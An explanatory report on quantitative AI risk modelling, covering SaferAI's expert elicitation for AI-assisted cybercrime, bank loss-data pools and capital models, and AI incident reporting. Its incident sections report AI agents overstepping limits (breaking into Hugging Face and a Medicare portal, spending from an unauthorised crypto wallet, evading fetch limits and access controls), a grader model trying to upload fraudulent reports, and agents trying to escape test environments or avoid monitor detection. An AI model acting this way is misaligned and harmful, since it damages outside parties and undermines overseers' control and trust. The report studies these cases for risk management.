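The team first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, past cases and an expert's review. To estimate how AI would change each factor, it then used two sets of test problems: Cybench, which has puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts estimated, for example, how likely a ransomware gang would be to break into a small firm with help from an AI that could solve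 a given problem. Once experts have answered for easy and hard problems, a new model's test score can be converted into a risk estimate without another workshop.

Working out that score takes judgment too. The best agent the team knew of on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 problems, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The team then added the ranks from the easiest problem upward (1 + 2 + 3 and so on) and stopped at problem 14, because including the 15th would have taken the total past 113. It therefore placed the agent at problem 14. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but another modeller could defend a different rule, and the choice affects every later step.

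### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study. The study covered one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people used ransomware against small firms. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of test difficulty, but the team skipped steps at which attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

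For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They worked alone at first, then met online to discuss their reasons in a session led by superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Afterwards they gave their final estimates alone.

The discussion raised points that a test score would miss. One was that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang may not be technical, since the gang LockBit had asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit. An AI that writes good code does not remove that barrier. Experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

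SaferAI's own account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, puts the cost of this one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. A large developer could easily afford that, and eight weeks would fit between two of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Experts are harder to recruit, since about four in five of those approached did not take part.

For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, each with a written background, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

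The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each run, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. All the values in a run come from the same expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the result is pessimistic too. Together, the results give a central estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

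### Small changes multiply

An illustrative example shows why the four factors need separate estimates.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $6 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $67.5 million | 3.4 times |

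Expected damage more than triples, even though no factor grows by more than half. An expert looking at any single row might reasonably call the change modest.

Separating the factors also shows where the increase comes from. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the extra attempts and the higher success rate each account for a third of the increase, the extra groups for 18% and the higher damage for 15%. Murray and colleagues used this method on their nine scenarios and found that no factor contributed most in all of them. A developer could use the same breakdown to choose safeguards, for example by concentrating on automated attacks if the number of attempts was the main contributor to the risk.

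Errors multiply too. If each of the four estimates could plausibly be half or double the true value, the error in the total depends on whether the individual errors are related. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total could be wrong by a factor of about four, and the $67.5 million becomes a range from $17 million to $270 million. If all four errors point the same way, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16, which widens the range to between $4 million and $1.1 billion. SaferAI's models assume the factors are independent, which SaferAI acknowledges is a simplification. For instance, attackers who find that an attack pays well will probably attempt it more often.

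The calculation gives inherent risk, because the team assumed that criminals could use all of the AI's capabilities. A developer would have to add a factor for how often criminals get past its safeguards. In the example, AI adds $47.5 million a year to the $20 million of damage that criminals cause without it. Safeguards that prevented 80% of this increase would leave $9.5 million of it, for a total of $29.5 million. They could not reduce the original $20 million, so a register should show the damage caused without AI separately from the increase.

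### Where the estimates diverged

The nine experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. They also disagreed more about quantities when they imagined a more capable AI.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as people who recognise that they might be wrong should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their uncertainty sensibly and others hardly did. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

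Both real and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% lower gives a total that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the human figure, an elevenfold gap. The team found that people and models could differ more than tenfold on how much AI increased the total risk.

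Nobody knows whether the human experts or the model came closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues suspect that the model's totals are too low, which matters because the other eight scenarios rest on its estimates alone. The human experts' totals also call for caution because they were so skewed that the average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of extreme draws accounted for much of the expected damage.

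With the AI available in late 2025, the simulated experts' risk estimates rose in seven scenarios but, oddly, fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical reason. The model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which alone can lower an average.

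The estimated risk can fall even when a simulated expert raises its estimate of the damage from a typical attack, because of the formula the team used for quantities. The formula sets the mean at (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. Suppose the baseline damage has a most likely value of $5 million and runs from $2 million to $20 million. The mean is $7 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $5.5 million but narrows the range to between $4 million and $7 million, the mean drops to $5.5 million.

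The team advised against using the exact numbers for decisions, and suggested using them to compare risks and set priorities. But if the simulated experts underestimate some kinds of attack more than others, the ranking will be wrong too.

### What structure can repair

SaferAI's earlier pilot is the clearest example of what a structured process reveals. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with an AI's help. They gave every expert a baseline probability of 25% without AI, and split the experts into two groups with identical information.

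On the first problem, the four people in Group A started with estimates from 27% to 35%. After a five-minute discussion, they all gave 28% or 29%. In Group B, one expert dropped from 75% to 30%. On the second problem, Group A's final answers ranged from 35% to 45%, while everyone in Group B gave 27% or 28%.

If the organisers had invited only Group B, its close agreement would have looked like strong evidence. Inviting two groups showed them that each had settled on a different argument. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from an AI that solved hard problems. Group B thought hacking puzzles were too tidy to be much of a guide to real malware. Researchers can investigate this specific disagreement, whereas two reviewers who disagree over "low" and "very low" may never find out why.

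Participants also asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the problem every time or only once. A vague rating can hide different assumptions about all of these. The organisers had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question, which left five people who had completed every problem.

Having experts record a first estimate in private, before any discussion, helps limit anchoring on other people's views, but it leaves other anchors in place. Some participants in the pilot felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the problems came in order of difficulty. The 25% baseline may have held others back, given that one expert in Group B moved only to 25.5% on the first problem.

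A harder dispute is whether to break the risk into pieces at all. One commenter on SaferAI's account argued that experts would give better estimates if the organisers asked them for the total yearly damage. Experts who think about the total can allow for defenders improving their security or governments stepping in, but a fixed formula leaves these out. The commenter added that experts might agree on every small question and still reject the organisers' way of combining the answers, in which case the apparent agreement would hide most of the uncertainty.

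SaferAI replied that experts found narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total might be imagining different scenarios. It cited older research in favour of breaking estimates down, but conceded that it had not compared the two approaches for AI. It hopes to use both in future. This seems right for a register, since a large gap between the two results would give the developer a reason to look for a missing factor, as the banks' benchmark does.

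SaferAI takes nuclear power as its precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the assumptions were explicit, reviewers could dispute them one by one. The analysis also traced much of the risk to seemingly minor faults rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such faults. A poor estimate can therefore be useful if readers can see how it was made. However, nuclear engineers could study how individual pumps and valves failed, whereas AI developers have few components they understand as well.

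### How good are expert forecasts of AI risk?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so no workshop can establish that its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is right. Suppose one panel puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 3%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the first estimate and 74% under the second, so that outcome would be consistent with both.

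Cybercrime estimates are easier to check because losses occur every year. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, someone can review the model. However, SaferAI has not yet tested its estimates against real incidents, and says there is little data linking AI directly to harm.

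The best available evidence on calibration concerns AI progress, and it suggests that forecasters are poorly calibrated. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that killed 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

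According to a summary of the same research, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters did not expect these abilities until at least 2030, but AI already had some of them. Both groups predicted those abilities too late, despite the superforecasters' general forecasting skill. This doesn't show whether 0.3% or 1.5% is a good estimate, but it does show that a register which relies on experts to predict when a danger will arrive may recognise it years late.

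The conditional question limits the damage from this mistake. An expert who wrongly expected models to gain an ability in 2030 has still estimated how much that ability would raise the risk. When a test shows that a model has the ability, the developer can use that estimate without waiting for the forecast date. A register should therefore record estimates in the form "if the model can do this, the risk is that", and developers should use tests to find out what the model can do.

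Researchers have also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated results on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Their estimates had correlations of between 0.87 and 0.95 with the real results, and improved when the panels received more evidence. This is a real success, but a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a panel that always gave half the correct value would have a correlation of 1. Predicting test scores also doesn't show that a panel can predict how many criminals will use the model or how much damage they will do.

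Larger panels don't remove the need for these checks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the catastrophes always occurred together, it would be 10%. Readers can't work out the experts' overall estimate from their ratings of single risks, so a developer that asks a panel about each line of its register should also ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

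*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining structured estimates with calibration. A developer could do this by including questions that will be answered within months, such as how many jailbreaks outsiders will report by June or what share of test attacks the next set of filters will stop. After a few rounds, reviewers would know which experts tend to be too confident and could give their estimates less weight. Skill at predicting jailbreaks may not carry over to predicting catastrophes, but if an expert's 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, reviewers have good reason to widen that expert's other ranges too.

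## What can pooled incident data tell a developer?

The briefing pack for a bank's scenario workshop can include losses that other banks have reported in confidence to a shared pool. AI developers have no such pool. If they had one, a panel estimating how often an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) will break into someone else's computer system could start from how often this had happened across the industry.

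### How banks share their losses

The best-known pool belongs to ORX, a non-profit association founded in 2002 and owned by its members. Risk.net's *ORX report rounds up loss events for members* described its first five years. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest totals, which count losses before recoveries.

| | After five years | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
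| Institutions | 36 | 79 |
| Loss events | 63,554 | 1,292,110 |
| Total losses | €21.8 billion | €674 billion |
| Average loss per event | €343,000 | €522,000 |

A common rulebook makes the records comparable. Under ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011), banks submit quarterly reports of losses of €20,000 or more, sorted by business line, event type, product, process and country. They resend their whole history each time, so they can correct old entries. The rules also count losses with the same cause as one event, so a bank that overcharges thousands of customers because of one bad rounding rule reports a single event.

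ORX tests the data before releasing it, and the accounting firm PwC contacts banks about entries that look wrong. ORX also expects each member to arrange a yearly review by someone independent, who need not be an auditor.

To keep banks anonymous, ORX returns less detail than it collects. A bank submits the country where each loss occurred, but members get back only the region. When new members submit their past losses, ORX adds them in batches from at least four banks, so that nobody can match a jump in the data to one newcomer. A bank that leaves cannot withdraw its data, partly because the missing records would show which losses were its own.

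Banks also report their gross income, which lets ORX express losses per €100 of income. A bank with €50 million in losses may be running its operations better than one with €10 million if it does ten times as much business. The losses and income have to cover the same activities, so a bank that doesn't report its American losses must leave out its American income too.

Pooled data can show changes that a single bank would miss. Total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. A bank with two such failures that year could not have known whether they were part of a trend or just bad luck.

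### Why another bank's loss needs adjusting

Banks can also collect losses from news reports and court records. These sources usually explain what went wrong, but they over-represent large losses. The biggest case that ORX (2026) listed in its news service for January was a $556.8 million payment by the American health group Kaiser Permanente, roughly a thousand times the average loss in the confidential pool.

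Suppose an industry has 1,000 losses of €50,000 and ten of €50 million. If journalists report all ten large losses and one in a hundred of the small ones, a public database will contain ten of each. Large losses would then make up half of the database's entries, though they are only about 1% of the losses that occurred.

A confidential pool largely avoids this bias but contains less about causes, as the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS pointed out in 2011. At the time, ORX asked banks for causes only when a loss reached €10 million, and let them choose up to three from a standard list. Another bank can't learn what to repair from an entry such as "internal systems failure". ORX has since added a shared classification of causes, according to its *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025).

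A bank must then decide which losses are relevant. A bank with no trading floor can reasonably drop a rogue trader's losses. But a bank could drop a large fraud only because it would raise the estimate, so the US regulators wanted written criteria and a documented reason for every exception.

The losses that remain may need scaling. Say a bank with €20 billion in income loses €50 million to a fraud, and a bank with €2 billion in income wants to know what the same fraud would cost it. If losses grow in proportion to income, the smaller bank would lose €5 million. If they grow with the square root of income, it would lose about €16 million. If the loss doesn't depend on income, as when a thief empties a single account, it might lose the full €50 million. The regulators required evidence for whichever rule a bank chose.

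Pooled data for the most recent years are also incomplete. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examined more than 700,000 ORX events at 74 large banks. On average, banks took more than a year to discover a loss and enter it in their accounts, and longer for internal fraud and improper business practices. Much of the misconduct that preceded the 2008 financial crisis appeared in their accounts only afterwards.

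### What AI has instead

The AI Incident Database is the closest thing the AI industry has to a shared record of failures. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018, and members of the public submit media reports for editors to review. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents by September 2023. Counting reports would therefore overstate the number of incidents about fivefold, and even the incident count depends on what journalists choose to cover.

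Dixon and Frase also examined another database, the AIAAIC Repository, which had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. The two databases use different definitions of harm and record different details, so a researcher cannot simply merge them.

Automation increases coverage but doesn't settle what counts as an incident. The OECD's monitor uses software to label news stories as incidents or hazards (events that could lead to harm). In OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), the explanations for two articles on the same news contradict each other on whether harm had occurred. The monitor also has an entry for OpenAI's decision to close its Preparedness team, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Closing a safety team may well raise risk, but a bank would record it as a weaker control,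 not a loss event. MIT's tracker sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, which helps with analysis but adds no new incidents.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched conversations with AI that people had posted on X. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the think tank found 698 cases of scheming in more than 180,000 conversations, and the number rose 4.9-fold in six months. Nobody can say how much more often models misbehaved without knowing how much people used AI. If use of agents quadrupled over the period, the rate per use rose by only about a fifth. People are also more likely to post a conversation in which something strange happens.

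### Why companies don't share

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, looked back on eight years of this work and concluded that the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incident data had not appeared. McGregor mainly blames liability, because a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand that account to the person's lawyers. This legal risk became more obvious in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

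McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would not help an auditor, who would see the new requirement without the incident that explains it.

American pilots can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by the space agency NASA rather than the regulator that could punish them. NASA protects pilots' identities, and those who report promptly get limited immunity for accidental violations. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They studied nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems both helped people learn from mistakes and held companies accountable, since the threat of a fine discourages honest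 reports. They suggest that each goal may need its own system.

In 2026, the Linux Foundation proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential exchange for AI security incidents. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina welcomed the idea but noted that it had no equivalent of NASA, which runs the confidential reporting system for US aviation. Participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could only observe. Accascina wanted individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons from them to be public by default.

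A reader commenting below the article raised a harder problem. Pilots report incidents partly because they get immunity, which lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies after a summer of security breaches. Air traffic controllers can also see that a plane is in the wrong place even if the pilot doesn't report it, but nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its agents.

Banks had an incentive to share their loss data. Those that used their own capital models had to include external losses, and ORX gives its global data only to members, who have to contribute their own. A regulator could create the same incentive for AI developers by requiring them to base their risk estimates partly on incidents at other companies.

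Some AI developers already share information privately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in safeguards, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. The institute found it unclear how companies use the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged, so the agreement does not yet make anyone's risk register easier to audit.

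### What companies have to report

By November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted incident-reporting rules specifically for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. China's rule concerns illegal content, so it would not cover most of the failures in this section.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on severity, and then requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies that sign the code must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. Their reports would contain far more about causes than most ORX records do.

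But the reports go to the authorities, and developers may never see one another's. McGregor adds that the EU and California rules cover only the most serious cases, and that no infrastructure exists to collect, analyse and distribute reports at scale. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as hazard, failure and incident, and set out a path to federal reporting. McGregor would start with security incidents, because companies are less likely to resist and governments already know how to share information about software vulnerabilities.

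### What a pool could have held in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases in which its models acted without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 cases on the page by October 16. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

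The following incidents became public through OpenAI's page, journalists, researchers or the Australian government.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Agents made over 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki | From mid-May | September, in a Reuters report |
| An agent got into non-public files behind an Australian Medicare portal | June or July | OpenAI told the government on September 10 |
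| A model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | June 26 | OpenAI found out in September and published the case in October |
| An AI model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports | October 6 | On OpenAI's page by October 16 |

The Medicare portal held health spending statistics, and the agent did not reach any individual's medical data. Australia's acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The government objected more strongly to the delay. OpenAI had sent its warning to a department's generic email address, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

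Accounts differ even on the date of the breach, which Xinhua put in June and the Associated Press on July 18. The warning came at least 72 days later by Xinhua's account and 54 days later by the AP's. A legal deadline would have shortened this gap only if the law covered a breach this minor and OpenAI already knew about it. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that doesn't check its logs can delay its warning indefinitely.

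OpenAI did not publish the wiki incident at first because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar incidents may be sensible when choosing stories for the public, but it makes a count inaccurate, because a count has to include repeat cases as well as first ones. Outside researchers also traced OpenAI's agents to sites beyond those already known, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The published cases therefore give only a minimum count.

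Anthropic published its own list in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on what the model could fetch

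Some cases involved US government websites. In one, a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A confidential pool could hold both, which would help its staff notice when two reports described the same event.

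The best argument for pooling is that OpenAI and Anthropic made similar mistakes. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that both largely blamed small operational errors that left models connected to the internet, along with tasks so hard that the models tried to cheat. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on July 30. If OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its records, as the commenter on Accascina's article believed, one company's incident helped another find a fault within days. A pool could have done this earlier if anyone had reported the wiki incident in May, but OpenAI would have had to notice it first.

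Both companies later said their incidents had gone further than they first reported. ORX has its members resend their full history, which would suit AI well because early accounts remain provisional.

### Could AI developers run their own ORX?

ORX can hide each bank among 78 others, but SaferAI's 2025 review found only twelve AI companies with safety frameworks. Some incidents would identify the company even if the pool removed its name. Any reader of a record about agents attacking a model-hosting company in July 2026 would think of OpenAI. Removing enough detail to prevent this would also remove most of what other developers could learn. An independent body could instead keep the full records and publish the lessons, as NASA does for pilots.

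Banks can also add up their losses because they measure them all in euros. AI developers would have to compare 15,000 unwanted wiki edits, a false tip about a homicide and a look at unpublished health statistics. Few such incidents would reach ORX's €20,000 threshold, and the worst effects would often fall on people outside the company. A pool could use a severity scale based on what the agent accessed, whether anyone could undo the damage and how many people it affected. Developers would still disagree about how many small breaches equal one large one, so reporting each severity level separately would be safer.

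How a pool counts events matters as much as how it measures harm. ORX's rule on common causes would count the wiki edits as one event. If a single configuration error had connected a hundred test runs to the internet and agents had misbehaved in ten of them, the rule would also count those ten breaches as one event. That is reasonable for counting failed controls, but it hides how readily the model misbehaved once the control had failed. An AI pool should record both the number of events and the number of breaches.

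Old incidents lose relevance faster in AI than in banking. In September, OpenAI discovered the case in which a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family used the cryptocurrency wallet. By mid-October, OpenAI's flagship was the next generation, GPT-6 Astra. If developers took as long as banks to discover and record incidents, much of the pooled data would concern models that few people still used. Records about controls would stay useful longer, because a missing internet block is dangerous with any capable model.

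The most important missing figure is exposure, such as total hours of agent use, which is the AI equivalent of a bank's gross income. Nineteen incidents in ten million hours would be a far lower rate than 19 in ten thousand. OpenAI published its incident count without such a total, so readers cannot calculate a rate or compare OpenAI with other developers.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents, or about two per 100,000 runs. With only three incidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

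This figure may still understate the danger. The incidents happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, and a model without a connection could not have attacked an outside website. If only 10,000 of the runs had a working connection, the relevant rate was 30 per 100,000, about 14 times as high. A useful exposure figure would account for what an agent had permission and opportunity to do, as well as how long it ran.

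Unequal monitoring also distorts comparisons. Central Banking's *Op risk incidents average over 100 a year among central banks* describes a 2026 pool in which 31 central banks reported an average of 111 incidents in a year, with a median of 53. One bank reported 1,000, or 29% of the total. That bank may be badly run, or it may record minor incidents that others leave out. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation traffic, so its count could rise next year even if its models behave better. Shaming the developers that report the most incidents would encourage developers to monitor less carefully.

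### What 32 quiet years can rule out

The pooled data include no catastrophes because no frontier model has yet caused one. This is evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose eight developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, for a total of 32 developer-years. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate of r per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is e^(−rn). The highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is about 3/n, or about 0.09 per developer-year when n is 32.

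With 32 developer-years, the upper bound is 3/32, or about 9.4% a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the absence of recorded catastrophes alone cannot rule out one per developer every eleven years.

| Record without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| One developer for four years | 75% |
| Eight developers for four years | 9.4% |
| 79 developers for ten years | 0.38% |
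| 3,000 developer-years | 0.1% |

By pooling their data, the eight developers can rule out much more than one could alone, but they would need another 371 years to reach 3,000 developer-years. Banks face the same problem with their one-in-a-thousand-year losses. The 79 banks in ORX's 2026 report would need 38 years to accumulate 3,000 bank-years, although they at least have large losses to study in the meantime.

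The calculation also assumes that every year is equally informative, which favors AI developers. A chatbot from 2023 could not have done much damage if it had operated out of control on the internet, so a year without incidents then is little evidence about the safety of an agent that can break into a government portal. If only the latest year counts, the eight developers have eight relevant years, and the upper limit rises to 37.5%. Developers also copy one another's methods, so all eight could share a fault that has not yet caused an incident. In that case, their eight years are not independent tests.

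The 9.4% figure is not an estimate of the risk. A developer may have good reasons to believe the risk is much lower, such as tests showing that its models lack a dangerous skill. It should base its register on those reasons, with the absence of catastrophes as minor support.

### Counting near misses

A pool could include smaller events, which happen often enough to measure. Wei and Heim define an incident to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. By this definition, many of the 2026 cases belong in a pool even though they caused almost no loss.

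Developers already produce some of these numbers. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single responses). At a million completions a day, that could mean almost a hundred cases. A developer with this much data would notice within days if a new model doubled the rate, but might need centuries to detect a change in the rate of catastrophes.

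Near misses are also good evidence about controls. In June, an OpenAI model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model grading the work did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. A developer whose register rated automated grading as a strong safeguard should have lowered that rating after this case, even if nobody was harmed.

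Estimating the risk of rare disasters from small events is much harder, because the two often have different causes. A bank that halved its retail fraud, for example, would still be exposed to the rare corporate-finance cases that cost banks the most. Likewise, when an agent evades a download limit to finish its task, a developer learns little about whether criminals could use a model to make a biological weapon. The developer learns more about the risk that an agent will ignore a restriction on copying itself, since in both cases a model gets round a control.

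The monthly count of near misses may fall because a more capable model misbehaves less, or because it has become better at avoiding detection. Developers can check by planting violations and measuring how many their monitors catch, as the payments department did with its 20 planted errors.

Near misses are most informative when the record includes how far each one got. Suppose agents at several developers try to leave their test environments 200 times in a year, and three barriers stand between them and serious harm. The first barrier stops 190 attempts, the second stops nine of the remaining ten, and the third stops the last one.

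A developer can estimate from these records that the first barrier fails 5% of the time and the second 10%, so about one attempt a year will reach the third. But the third barrier has stopped the only attempt it has faced, and even a barrier that fails 90% of the time would have a 10% chance of doing that. The pool's members should expect serious harm about once a century if the third barrier fails 1% of the time, and every two years if it fails half the time. The developers will have to test that barrier themselves, because waiting for agents to test it would take decades or end in serious harm.

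## How do banks turn losses into a capital figure, and how stable is it?

Banks also have to estimate losses far larger than any in their records. For years they usually did this with the loss distribution approach, a statistical method taken from insurers. It combines a model of how often losses occur with a model of how large they are to estimate the 99.9th percentile of yearly losses, which supervisors used as the capital figure until they withdrew the option. An AI developer could run the same calculation on incident records or a workshop's estimates. The steps are easy to follow and repeat, but the result can triple after a change in the inputs too small to detect in ten years of data.

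### From single losses to a bad year

For one type of loss, let N be the number of losses in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on their sizes. The total for the year is

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The bank fits one distribution to the yearly loss counts, usually the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. It fits another to the loss sizes. A computer simulates a year by drawing a count, drawing that many losses and adding them up. After a million simulated years, the bank sorts the totals, and the 1,000th largest is its 99.9% yearly loss. The bank does this for each cell of its grid of business lines and event types, or for groups of cells, then combines the results.

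Peters and colleagues modelled a medium-sized bank with many routine losses and a few severe ones. Their parameters give these figures:

| | Routine losses | Severe losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average number a year | 990 | 10 |
| Median loss | €69,000 | €163,000 |
| Average loss | €100,000 | €3.7 million |
| Expected yearly loss | €99 million | €37 million |
| 99.9% yearly loss | €113 million | €1.8 billion |

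Routine losses cost this bank more than severe losses in an average year. But routine losses hardly vary, so even their one-in-a-thousand year is only 14% worse than average, while a one-in-a-thousand year for severe losses is almost 50 times worse than average.

### Why one loss makes the bad year

The severe losses in this example follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, with mean μ = 12 and standard deviation σ = 2.5. The median loss is e^12, or €163,000. About 68% of losses fall between €13,000 and €2 million, and a few are far larger.

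The worst years nearly always contain one very large loss, and the other losses barely affect the total. A single loss of €1.8 billion happens about once in 1,000 years, while two losses of more than €900 million each would fall in the same year only about once in 250,000 years. This is typical of heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values remain fairly likely.

This allows a shortcut. If λ is the average number of losses a year and F(z) is the share of losses no larger than z, the chance that the yearly total exceeds a very large amount z is about λ × (1 − F(z)). Setting this chance to 0.001 and solving for z gives

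capital ≈ F⁻¹(1 − 0.001/λ)

where F⁻¹ converts a share of losses back into a loss size. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2011), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, credit this formula, the single-loss approximation, to Böcker and Klüppelberg.

With ten losses a year, 1 − 0.001/10 is 0.9999, so the bank needs the loss size that only one in 10,000 losses exceeds. On a bell curve, that point lies 3.719 standard deviations above the mean, so capital is about e^(12 + 2.5 × 3.719), or €1.78 billion. Adding the expected yearly loss of €37 million raises the estimate to €1.81 billion, close to the €1.87 billion that Peters and colleagues got from a full simulation.

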